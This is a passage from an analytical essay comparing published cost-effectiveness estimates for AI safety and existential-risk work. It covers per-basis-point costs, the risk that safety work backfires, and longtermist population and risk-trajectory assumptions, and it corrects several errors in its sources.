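Research on federal programmes suggests less stability. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that governments commonly restructure or end them. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* found that major repeals from 1877 to 2012 came in bursts, typically when a united party took power after a long time in the minority. Scheffler (2024) describes how the Affordable Care Act, the American health law of 2010, survived but lost significant sections, leaving it far more modest than the version the president signed.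 He attributes this partly to compromises that helped legislators pass the law but made it less durable.

These findings are compatible with Freitas-Groff's, because he counts a policy as in force if some version of it remains. A safety law could still count after losing the clause that mattered. He also found that policies that attracted a lot of attention persisted less, and saw signs that in Congress a failed bill often passes later in a weaker form. Both are reasons to expect a prominent AI law to last less well than an obscure referendum.

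Long persistence also adds less value for AI than for other causes. If an animal welfare law lasts 100 years instead of five, its benefit is 20 times as large, assuming each year is worth the same. A law that makes AI developers take precautions has most of its value before and during the dangerous period. If that period comes in the early 2030s and the outcome is then settled, the law adds little value in later decades. Freitas-Groff notes that a law against an existential risk may stop mattering because the risk ends some other way.

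No comparable data exist on how likely a given sum is to get a law passed. When a reader asked Freitas-Groff whether anyone could estimate how likely advocacy spending is to produce reform, he thought it was possible but had no study ready. Analysts usually fill this gap with the advocates' own impressions or a round number.

Dividing credit is a separate problem. Suppose a bill passed only because two groups both supported it. Each can truthfully claim the whole benefit, so adding up their claims counts it twice. If three groups supported the bill and any two would have been enough, no single group changed the outcome, and their claims add up to zero. The *Shapley value* avoids both errors by averaging what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. It gives each group half of the benefit in the first case and a third in the second. Funders deciding whether to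 give still need to know what others will do, but using Shapley values stops several funders from each reporting the same success as their own.

### When the work might make things worse

A log-normal distribution contains only positive numbers, so an analyst who uses one for every input rules out the possibility that the work does harm. Safety work could plausibly do harm. The SoGive paper points out that people from the community worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Alexander Berger, of Coefficient Giving, has cited the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the largest effects of concern about AI risk was to speed up AI. Berger did not endorse the claim, but thought it had received too little attention.

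Commenters on Taylor's model described other ways safety work could backfire. Researchers may reassure governments that a dangerous system is under control, or publish insights that help people build more powerful systems. Fixing small failures might also prevent a minor disaster that would have led to stronger safeguards.

The size of these effects is also a guess, because nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without the safety community. Others might have founded similar companies a little later, and a company founded by people who worry about safety may be more careful than the one it displaces. Still, even a moderate chance of harm changes the estimate a lot. If a grant either lowers the risk by one unit or raises it by one, the expected reduction is 0.4 units with a 70% chance of helping, 0.2 with a 60% chance, and zero with a 50% chance.

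Taylor replied that with so much at stake, the harms would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits. But if the harm is a higher chance of extinction, a larger V multiplies the harm and the benefit equally, so it can't change which is bigger.

The SoGive paper counts only the positive part of the community's effect because it considers technical research relatively harmless. It considers favouring work that seems unlikely to do damage, such as interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. It concedes that safety work could still draw attention to how powerful AI could become, but suggests that AI now gets so much attention that a little more would make no difference. That argument is more convincing in 2026 than it would have been in 2012. The paper doesn't answer the worry about research that makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell.

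### When the benefit comes all at once

Dividing the field's effect by its budget also assumes that benefits grow smoothly with money. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a related habit they call "myopic marginalism", in which charity evaluators measure what past dollars achieved and expect the next dollar to achieve about the same. This works for bed nets, because one more net protects roughly as many children as the last, but it fails when support has no effect until it reaches a tipping point.

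The main examples are oppressive customs. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Persuading the first families brought them little benefit and may have hurt their daughters' chances of marriage, but persuading the family that made the minority large enough was worth as much as ending the whole practice. An evaluator who measured returns before then would have called the campaign a failure. Campaigns for laws have the same structure, because a law either passes or fails.

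Côté and Steuwer think Shapley values would give the right answer in principle, but calculating them requires knowing where the tipping point is, which is hard to estimate because past cases are few and may not resemble the new one. They also reject the view that donors should stay with programmes that have proved effective, because a test that can't detect success in one kind of programme gives no reason to think that kind is worse. They think donors may reasonably prefer known odds to unknown ones but aren't rationally required to, so giving to either kind of charity is permissible.

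A defender of expected value can reply that a donor doesn't need to know where the tipping point is. Suppose a law would pass once its supporters have spent some amount between $1 million and $100 million, and every whole number of millions is equally likely. Then each million has a 1% chance of being the one that gets the law passed, so its expected value is 1% of the law's value, even though 99 of the 100 possible grants would have changed nothing.

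The reply rebuts the claim that lumpy benefits make marginal estimates meaningless. But it replaces a measured return with a probability distribution that someone has to invent for lack of information, which was Côté and Steuwer's complaint. The estimated return also depends on the shape of that distribution. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 million and $100 million, and supporters will spend only $20 million. Another $1 million would not change the law's chance of passing, but another $60 million would bring the total to $80 million and give it a 60% chance. A funder who assesses $1 million grants one at a time would reject all 60 and never consider making them together.

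## What have published estimates for AI safety work found?

Since 2017, at least eleven groups and individuals have published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, or of work on existential risk in general. Eight of the estimates convert to between $10 million and $330 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduced. If only the eight billion people alive today count, reducing risk at about $3.4 billion per basis point would be as cost-effective as bed nets in Nigeria, so all eight look better than nets. But the most optimistic and most pessimistic of all the published estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

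### Two models from 2017

Barry and Melchin, summer research fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism, built the Causal Networks Model to trace how money given to one cause affects others. For example, a campaign for cage-free eggs harms people slightly by raising carbon emissions, because cage-free hens produce eggs less efficiently. With the model's default settings, $1 million spent on existential risk reduces that risk by 0.13 percentage points if it funds policy and strategy, 0.05 if it funds research and 0.03 if it funds outreach. That is about $77,000, $200,000 and $333,000 per basis point, respectively. The first figure is close to the $90,000 implied by Anna Salamon's 2009 talk.

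A footnote gives a much higher cost, assuming that existential risk by 2050 is 7% and that 10,000 researchers, at $50,000 each per year, could halve it in a decade. That is $5 billion to reduce the risk by 350 basis points, or $14 million per basis point, about 70 times the model's own figure for research. Barry told a commenter that the next researcher probably achieves far more than the average researcher among 10,000, which may explain part of the gap. An error may explain the rest, since the two fellows warned that they had already found a fair number of mistakes of a few orders of magnitude.

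The commenter thought the $50,000 salary was about ten times too low, because researchers have overheads and twice the money doesn't buy twice as much good research. In one survey, organisations said they would give up about $4 million in donations to make a senior hire three years sooner. Barry agreed that the salary should be higher. At $500,000, the footnote's method gives $143 million per basis point, or about $8 per healthy year, counting only people alive now. In the same model, deworming costs $16 per healthy year and research into meat substitutes costs $4.

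Barry and Melchin concluded that work on existential risk would beat every other cause even if their estimates were orders of magnitude too high. Their default settings support this conclusion, but in a footnote, a tenfold increase in one salary is enough to put meat substitutes ahead.

The Oxford Prioritisation Project spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, and modelled a donation to MIRI. According to another comment on the Causal Networks Model, the project found AI work about ten times less cost-effective than the two fellows had, but still better than global poverty charities for people alive today. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L concluded that the project had produced useful quantitative models, but that its impact fell short of their expectations in many areas.

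### Dividing the field's effect by its cost

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere estimates the cost-effectiveness of the AI safety community's work so far. He assumes that the community has 300 to 10,000 people, who have worked in it for three to seven years on average. Using this and his guesses about salaries and the risk removed, he estimates a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of existential risk removed, with a median of $27 million.

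The mean cost per basis point of risk removed is $94 billion because of a few simulated cases in which the community achieved almost nothing. Sempere also averaged the risk removed per dollar, which came to 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. The $7.4 million figure is the relevant one for a funder who wants to know how much risk a grant will remove in expectation.

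SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller than Sempere assumed, that it had removed more risk, and that careers in it had been much shorter. All three changes would lower the estimated cost. SoGive also suspected that each person costs more than $70,000 to $150,000 a year, which would raise it. Spending per worker was over $500,000 in 2025, and using that figure would raise the median estimate to roughly $130 million.

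*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, covers future work. Its author spent a couple of hours on it and offered it as a rough sketch. In the cautious case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point, an expected reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) for 200,000 researcher-years. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, an expected reduction of 250 basis points for 12,500 researcher-years.

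The author concludes that a researcher saves one life a year in the cautious case and one every five minutes in the middle case. The post gives no costs, but at $500,000 per researcher per year, a basis point costs $100 billion in the cautious case and $25 million in the middle one. If only people alive today count, a funder who believed the cautious case would do about 29 times as much good by buying bed nets as by funding this research.

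One commenter suspected that most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may not affect the risk of extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers do worthwhile work can adjust the estimate. Dividing the same benefit among 200 people would make each look ten times as valuable, but the field would be no more cost-effective because funders still pay all 2,000.

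Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated the value of one career. Hazem, a first-year university student, wanted to know how much an entrepreneur would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as a safety researcher. The main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe;
- a 5% fall in that risk each time the field's total research doubles;
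- 3.6 working years before AGI arrives, in which a beginner produces as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years, out of about 15,000 years for the whole field;
- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise fill the job;
- 90 billion present and future people at stake.

One estimate found that a career in AI safety would do $13.6 million of good, at $4,000 per life. An entrepreneur would have to donate $5.1 million a year to match it. These donations would total more than $13.6 million because saving a child from malaria does less good if AGI soon cures malaria or kills everyone.

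Hazem attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its published figure was 25%. Hazem didn't know where the lower number came from, but had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The $13.6 million is equivalent to saving about 3,400 of 90 billion lives, or reducing risk by 0.0004 basis points. If the researcher costs $500,000 a year, each basis point costs about $4.8 billion, which is less cost-effective than bednets when counting only people alive today. Hazem's career beats donating partly because the model includes so many future people. If the risk is 25% and nothing else changes, the cost falls to about $140 million per basis point.

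Hazem intended the estimate as a lower bound, but a true lower bound would have to allow for the possibility that safety research does harm, which the model leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "all of the difficulty" is in making the impact positive.

### Large projects and later dollars

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a cross-cause model that does allow for harm. Each run of the simulation draws a value for every input, then randomly determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. A comment on Hazem's post lists the default settings for a small project on AI misalignment. These settings give the project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is good 70% of the time. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

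In Rethink Priorities' model, most runs show no benefit, and a few show an enormous gain or loss. When users count effects over a long future, the average of 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and it stabilizes only after billions of runs. Rethink Priorities therefore describes the results as evidence for users to weigh, not as definitive comparisons.

Sempere quotes the model's defaults as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct figure is about $130 million to $330 million per basis point. His figures would be right only if the same spending reduced risk by 50 percentage points.

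Even the corrected costs may be too low, because Rethink Priorities measures a project's effect as a proportion of the yearly risk. If the total risk were 10% and the project removed 0.6% of that, it would remove only six basis points, at a cost of $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point.

Most of these estimates give an average over a whole project or field, but David Denkenberger of the disaster-food charity ALLFED and his colleagues tried to estimate a marginal cost. In papers from about 2021, they assumed that the world would spend $3 billion on AI safety in total, and asked what the last of those dollars would achieve. Their median estimate was $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $250 million per basis point. The funders on Manifund's list expected to spend about $2.5 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined, before allowing for double counting, so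 the three-billionth dollar may be close to the next one the field spends.

Denkenberger and his colleagues compared AI safety with resilient foods, which are ways to produce food when the sun is blocked or industry fails. They found that ALLFED's work was very probably more cost-effective, though ALLFED has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Outside evaluations put the two closer together. For instance, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities made an extremely rough estimate of $260 million per basis point for a pilot project to increase food production quickly, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. According to a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, both kinds of work save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion spent on AI safety and the first few hundred million dollars on resilient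 foods.

The Effective Institutions Project modelled work to improve powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office. It estimated the effect over 100 years of a single $100 million commitment to one institution as 100 basis points per $1 billion, or $10 million per basis point. One reader wondered whether the model assumed spending $100 million every year for a century on each of ten institutions, which would make the cost $1 billion per basis point. The model's makers confirmed that it assumed a single commitment to one institution, but said that they had built it to compare institutions and that readers should be very wary of the absolute numbers.

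*Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that ranks wealthy donors by the lives their gifts save. AI language models produced most of its estimates by combining existing research, and the site's creator reviewed some of the work. The site's estimate for AI safety is $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or $120 million per basis point, and does not distinguish average from marginal effects. This is about half of Denkenberger's estimate, and a commenter called the two in pretty good agreement. The agreement is weak confirmation because the language models relied heavily on earlier estimates from the same community.

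### Counting years of research

In its 2023 models of training programmes and events, the Center for AI Safety measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and avoided estimating risk. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now, at peak productivity, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). Other work counts for more or less. If an analyst thinks that a researcher has half the average ability but works on a topic twice as relevant, a year of that person's work still counts as one QARY.

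The table gives the results for seven programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Added research years | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |
| MLSS, a course for students | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
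| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

Atlas had wider aims than safety research, so the table undervalues it. The figure for the social event is hard to believe, since it implies that one gathering led to 150 extra years of safety research at $35 each. When an event costs so little, any overestimate of its benefit greatly inflates its estimated cost-effectiveness. The optimizer's curse is another reason to doubt the top entry. The estimate also wouldn't scale. Spending $1 million on such events would not produce 29,000 research years, because there are only so many researchers to invite.

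The Center for AI Safety measures benefit in research years partly because people can check the components of this unit sooner than they can check an effect on extinction risk. Organisers can track how many people participate, what topics they work on and whether they stay in the field. The weights for ability and relevance still depend on judgment, and they can dominate the result. The models include a hypothetical contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less prize money and a more relevant topic. Its estimated benefit is 490 research years, compared with 26 for the original. Since a smaller prize fund can't explain an increase, the judgment about relevance must multiply the benefit by about 19 or more.

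The estimates depend just as much on how they value future research. The Center for AI Safety counts a year of research as worth 20% less for each year it is delayed. A new subfield often grows exponentially, so people who start early can influence many who come later. At a 20% discount per year, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time, about when a student late in an undergraduate degree might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the best safety work needs more advanced AI systems might instead value research 20% more for each year of delay. One research year today would then be worth 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. The two values differ by a factor of 26, which is enough to change whether student or professional programmes are more cost-effective.

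The Metaculus forecast of October 2032 for general AI supports the discount, because a student who starts eight years of training in 2026 would finish two years after that date.

Comparing a student group with bed nets requires an estimate of how many research years it takes to remove one basis point of risk. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* implies 50 years in its middle case and 200,000 in its cautious case. If one QARY equals one of those years, the student group costs $350,000 per basis point in the middle case and $1.4 billion in the cautious case.

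Measuring benefits in research years also gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The Center for AI Safety suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goals. That would keep a funder's decisions consistent, but the funder would still need to work out what the rate should be.

### Counting minutes of video

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) applied the same approach to public communication. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos, the share that people watched, and scores for the importance of the audience, the clarity of the message and how far the message matched their own values. They then divided by the cost to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

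Good channels achieved 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for ten minutes, or buy about eight minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about eight minutes, or 24 if viewers in the United States count three times as much. The advertising figures exclude the cost of making the videos.

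The video makers quickly found errors. Abramovitch and Austin had given Michaël Trazzi's short videos a score of 18. Trazzi replied that their figure for his viewing time was wrong by an order of magnitude and that he had spent $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised the score to 389. Abramovitch defended counting Trazzi's unpaid time and thought the cost should be $26,000, which would lower the score to about 120, still more than six times the published figure.

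Abramovitch and Austin also disagreed with Trazzi about the audience scores, a dispute that better viewing data wouldn't settle. They gave Robert Miles's channel a 12 and Rational Animations, which has more views, a 4. Almost everyone they asked to name an AI safety YouTuber had mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. Trazzi thought a threefold difference was too large because Miles came to mind for being the earliest.

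*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A video that leads one viewer to change careers may do more than one that a million people watch and forget. But actions are much harder to count, and viewer-minutes are already used to promote new programmes. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a three-month scheme for 20 people by noting that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That figure is an average for existing channels, and new creators may do much worse.

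### The estimates side by side

The table below converts the estimates to dollars per basis point where possible. The figures for Hazem and the LessWrong post assume that a researcher costs $500,000 a year.

| Estimate | What the money pays for | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Barry and Melchin, default settings | Existential risk policy, research or outreach | $77,000 to $333,000 |
| Barry and Melchin, footnote | 10,000 researchers for a decade | $14 million |
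| Oxford Prioritisation Project | A donation to MIRI | About ten times the Causal Networks Model's |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | The three-billionth dollar for AI safety | $250 million (median) |
| Effective Institutions Project | Improving one institution | $10 million |
| Rethink Priorities, as Sempere quotes it | A project costing $8 billion to $20 billion | $130 million to $330 million |
| Sempere | The AI safety field so far | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion (median $27 million) |
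| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | The field over 5 or 20 years | $25 million (middle) or $100 billion (cautious) |
| Hazem | One early career | $4.8 billion, or $140 million with the corrected risk |
| *Introducing Impact List* | AI safety charities | $120 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Training programmes and events | No conversion ($35 to $209,000 per research year) |
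| Abramovitch and Austin | Good video channels | No conversion (150 to 300 viewer-minutes per dollar) |

Published estimates differ most on how much research can lower the risk. The two cases in the LessWrong post differ by a factor of 4,000. A factor of 250 comes from the amount of risk removed, and a factor of 16 from the amount of work needed to remove it. Forecasts of the risk itself differ less, by a factor of 66 between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

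The estimates also cover different spending and different risks. Sempere averages over all the field's work, including its cheap early years, whereas Denkenberger estimates the cost-effectiveness of a dollar spent late. The models from Barry and Melchin and from the Effective Institutions Project cover existential risk in general, so their figures may not apply to AI.

Simple mistakes matter about as much as these disagreements. Sempere's conversion of the Rethink Priorities figures was wrong by a factor of 83, and Hazem's probability was wrong by a factor of 33. Barry and Melchin's two figures for research differ by a factor of 70. Readers can find such errors only by redoing the arithmetic or looking up the source, because the wrong answers look as plausible as the correct ones.

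The cluster between $10 million and $330 million is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Two of its figures fall in that range only after correction, and it leaves out the results from one model's default settings and another's cautious case. The estimates are also not independent. Hazem, for instance, took the 5% reduction per doubling from a commenter's guess about Jordan Taylor's earlier model of AI safety careers.

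### Tests against results

Nobody has tested these estimates against the outcomes they predict. At $14 million per basis point, the Oxford Prioritisation Project's £10,000 would lower the risk by about a thousandth of a basis point. Nobody could detect a change that small, or even one a million times larger. Sempere's estimate covers work already done, but he still had to guess whether that work had removed 0.01 or 2 percentage points of risk.

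Readers such as Trazzi and the Samotsvety member have tested some of the inputs. The estimates in intermediate units could be tested more rigorously. For example, the Center for AI Safety's figures imply that its NeurIPS workshop will add 360 research years. An evaluator could compare attendees' later publications with those of similar researchers who did not attend. If the two groups had done the same amount of safety work by now, the figure of 360 would be hard to defend. If attendees had done much more, the workshop would look like a good way to produce research, but funders would still have to guess how much that research lowers the risk.

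## How much depends on the value given to the future?

The value of lowering extinction risk by one basis point depends on whose lives the funder counts and on how long humanity would go on if it survived. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction this century by one basis point for $1 billion. The table keeps that price fixed and changes only what the funder counts.

| What counts | Life-years at stake | Life-years saved by one basis point | Cost per life-year |
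|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today, with 40 years left each | 320 billion | 32 million | $31 |
| 10 billion people in every century, with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century | 5 trillion | 500 million | $2 |
| The same, but the risk falls to 0.001% per century after this one | 100 quadrillion | 10 trillion | $0.0001 |

Eight billion people with 40 years left each have a total of 320 billion years to live. Removing one basis point of risk saves 32 million of those years in expectation. At $1 billion per basis point, that is about $31 per year of life.

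In the other rows, 10 billion people are alive at any time, so a century contains a trillion life-years. If humanity gets through this century and then faces a 20% risk in each later one, its chance of surviving the next century is 80%, the next two 64%, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... comes to an expected five centuries, or 5 trillion life-years. If the later risk is only 0.001% per century, the sum is 100,000 centuries.

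The programme is identical in all three rows, but the cost per life-year varies by a factor of more than 300,000. Counting future people under a constant 20% risk accounts for a factor of only about 16. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the assumption about risk in later centuries.

All three results are better than both the roughly $170 per healthy year for bed nets in Nigeria and Coefficient Giving's standard of about $50. At this price, even a funder who gives no weight to future people can prefer the programme to nets. But if the price is $100 billion per basis point, as in the cautious case of the LessWrong post on AI safety research, the three results become $3,100, $200 and $0.01, and only a funder who expects a long, safe future should choose the programme over nets.

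### Why a constant risk makes the future small

The second row follows from a model by Toby Ord, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward*. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

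1. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity does survive it, the expected value from this century onwards is v × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …], which equals v/r.
3. The programme is therefore worth (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The size of the risk cancels out, so removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f centuries, and removing all of it is worth only one. For example, removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk raises the chance by only 0.1 points, but survival is then worth 100 centuries, so the gain is the same.

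A basis point is a fixed amount of risk, not a fraction of it, so the value of removing one does depend on r. Removing one saves 500 million life-years when the risk is 20% per century and 10 billion when the risk is 1%. In this model, greater danger therefore weakens the case for spending on prevention, unless it also makes a basis point cheaper to remove. People who argue that humanity is in great danger usually hope to strengthen that case.

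Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow, since later centuries may have more people living better lives. At a 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Neither gain is astronomical. Nor is the gain from removing a tenth of the risk in every century, which is worth five-ninths of a century if value stays constant.

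### Greaves and MacAskill's calculation

By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money, the best options do far more good in the far future than in the near future. They use bed nets as a comparison, at $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Most effects of spending money fade, but extinction is permanent. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill expect humanity to last a very long time if it avoids extinction. They consider futures that range from 10¹⁴ lives, if 10 billion people per century live on Earth for 10,000 centuries, to 10⁴⁵ lives, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

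The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest possible futures. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³². Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also use lower figures of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the second of which assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

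The table gives the lives that $100 saves in expectation.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid searches | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

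For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, at a cost of $10 billion per basis point. They intend both assumptions to be conservative but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work.

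If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety is the only option still open to funders that saves more lives per dollar than nets, so the most cautious version of the argument depends on the AI safety estimate, which has the least evidence. It also depends on counting future people. If only the eight billion people alive today count, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on nets. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* similarly argues that giving AI safety a high priority probably requires some concern for future people.

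Greaves and MacAskill also call the neglect of these problems crucial to their argument. When they wrote, Coefficient Giving was the only major foundation with AI as a key focus, and it was spending less than $30 million a year on AI. It now spends far more, so the next billion dollars may achieve less than they assumed.

### Thorstad's three corrections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these leave out three things. He worked through the figures in an earlier working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

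**Cumulative risk.** Nick Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this reduction must be in the total risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. People today can lower the risk this century but have little control over the risk in the distant future, so Bostrom's figure is right only if later generations keep the risk that low themselves.

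Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in their biosecurity estimates that each extinction prevented would save a million years of human life. If the risk of extinction from all causes were a constant 20% per century, preventing one would save only five centuries on average, and every cost per life-year would be 2,000 times higher.

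| Source of the pandemic risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | With a 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's working paper puts the top of the survey-based cost range at $1,000 instead of $10,000 because it miscopies the survey's lower risk estimate of 0.05% as 0.5%. Every corrected figure is less cost-effective than bed nets. If the risk is 1% per century, the costs are one-twentieth as high, and only the survey-based estimates can be more cost-effective than bed nets.

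The same correction matters less for AI because Greaves and MacAskill's original estimate was so high. Five centuries of 10 billion people leave 5 × 10¹⁰ lives at stake instead of 10¹⁴. The estimate falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.05, which is still twice the figure for nets.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the future population by multiplying the number of people a region could support by how long humanity might live there. Demographers instead estimate how many children people are likely to have. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 each, down from more than five in 1965, and women in South Korea have 1.1. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

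If the future holds 30 billion people living 70 years each, in addition to everyone alive now, reducing risk by one basis point for $1 billion costs about $4 per life-year. That is far more than the $0.0001 in the safe future, but much less than the cost when only present people count. With the same population, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious AI estimate would save about 0.04 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets. This small advantage could easily disappear if $1 billion reduced risk by less than they assumed.

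Birth rates could recover, for instance if groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. He leaves out digital minds, which may multiply for different reasons. A projection over many centuries is a guess, and so is the assumption that people will fill whatever space they have.

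Even if humans settle space, the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast they spread. Christian Tarsney's model compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with a certain gain of 10,000 healthy years of life today. If humans spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, prevention is better when the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years building up each planet before moving on, Thorstad calculates that the risk must be below about 0.15% for prevention to be better.

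### If the danger passes

Many people who believe that the risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has learned to build weapons that can destroy it but has not yet learned to control them. If humanity survives such a period, it may be safe for a very long time. The third row of the opening table is based on this assumption, and Thorstad agrees that it can make preventing extinction enormously valuable again.

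The cost per life-year depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries instead of one, the cost rises from $0.0001 to about $0.0007. If it lasts for 50, the cost is about $1.50, nearly the same as if the danger never ended, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak. The hypothesis is a bold one, because in the third row the risk has to fall by a factor of 20,000 and stay that low for an average of ten million years.

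But even a small chance of this makes the programme much more cost-effective. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall as in the third row and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, the expected cost is about $0.01 per life-year, 200 times lower than if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. Even a 1 in 20,000 chance of the safe future doubles the programme's value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

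The same reply argues that even a constant risk might be lower than critics assume. The economist Nicholas Stern's well-known figure is 0.1% per year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last another 1,000 years on average at a risk of 0.1% per year, and another 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, more than five times as long as Stern's rate implies.

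These replies show that nobody should calculate as if a permanent 20% risk were certain. But they make the result depend on the probability of a future that nobody can check, and a funder who puts that probability at 0.01% instead of 1% calculates a cost about 70 times higher. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people, and a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of reaching that future would still add a trillion expected lives. This is Pascal's mugging again, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how to treat very small probabilities.

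### Counting only people alive today

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) avoids the problem by leaving out people who don't yet exist. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well things go for particular people, and creating a new happy person adds little or no value. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it would kill everyone alive.

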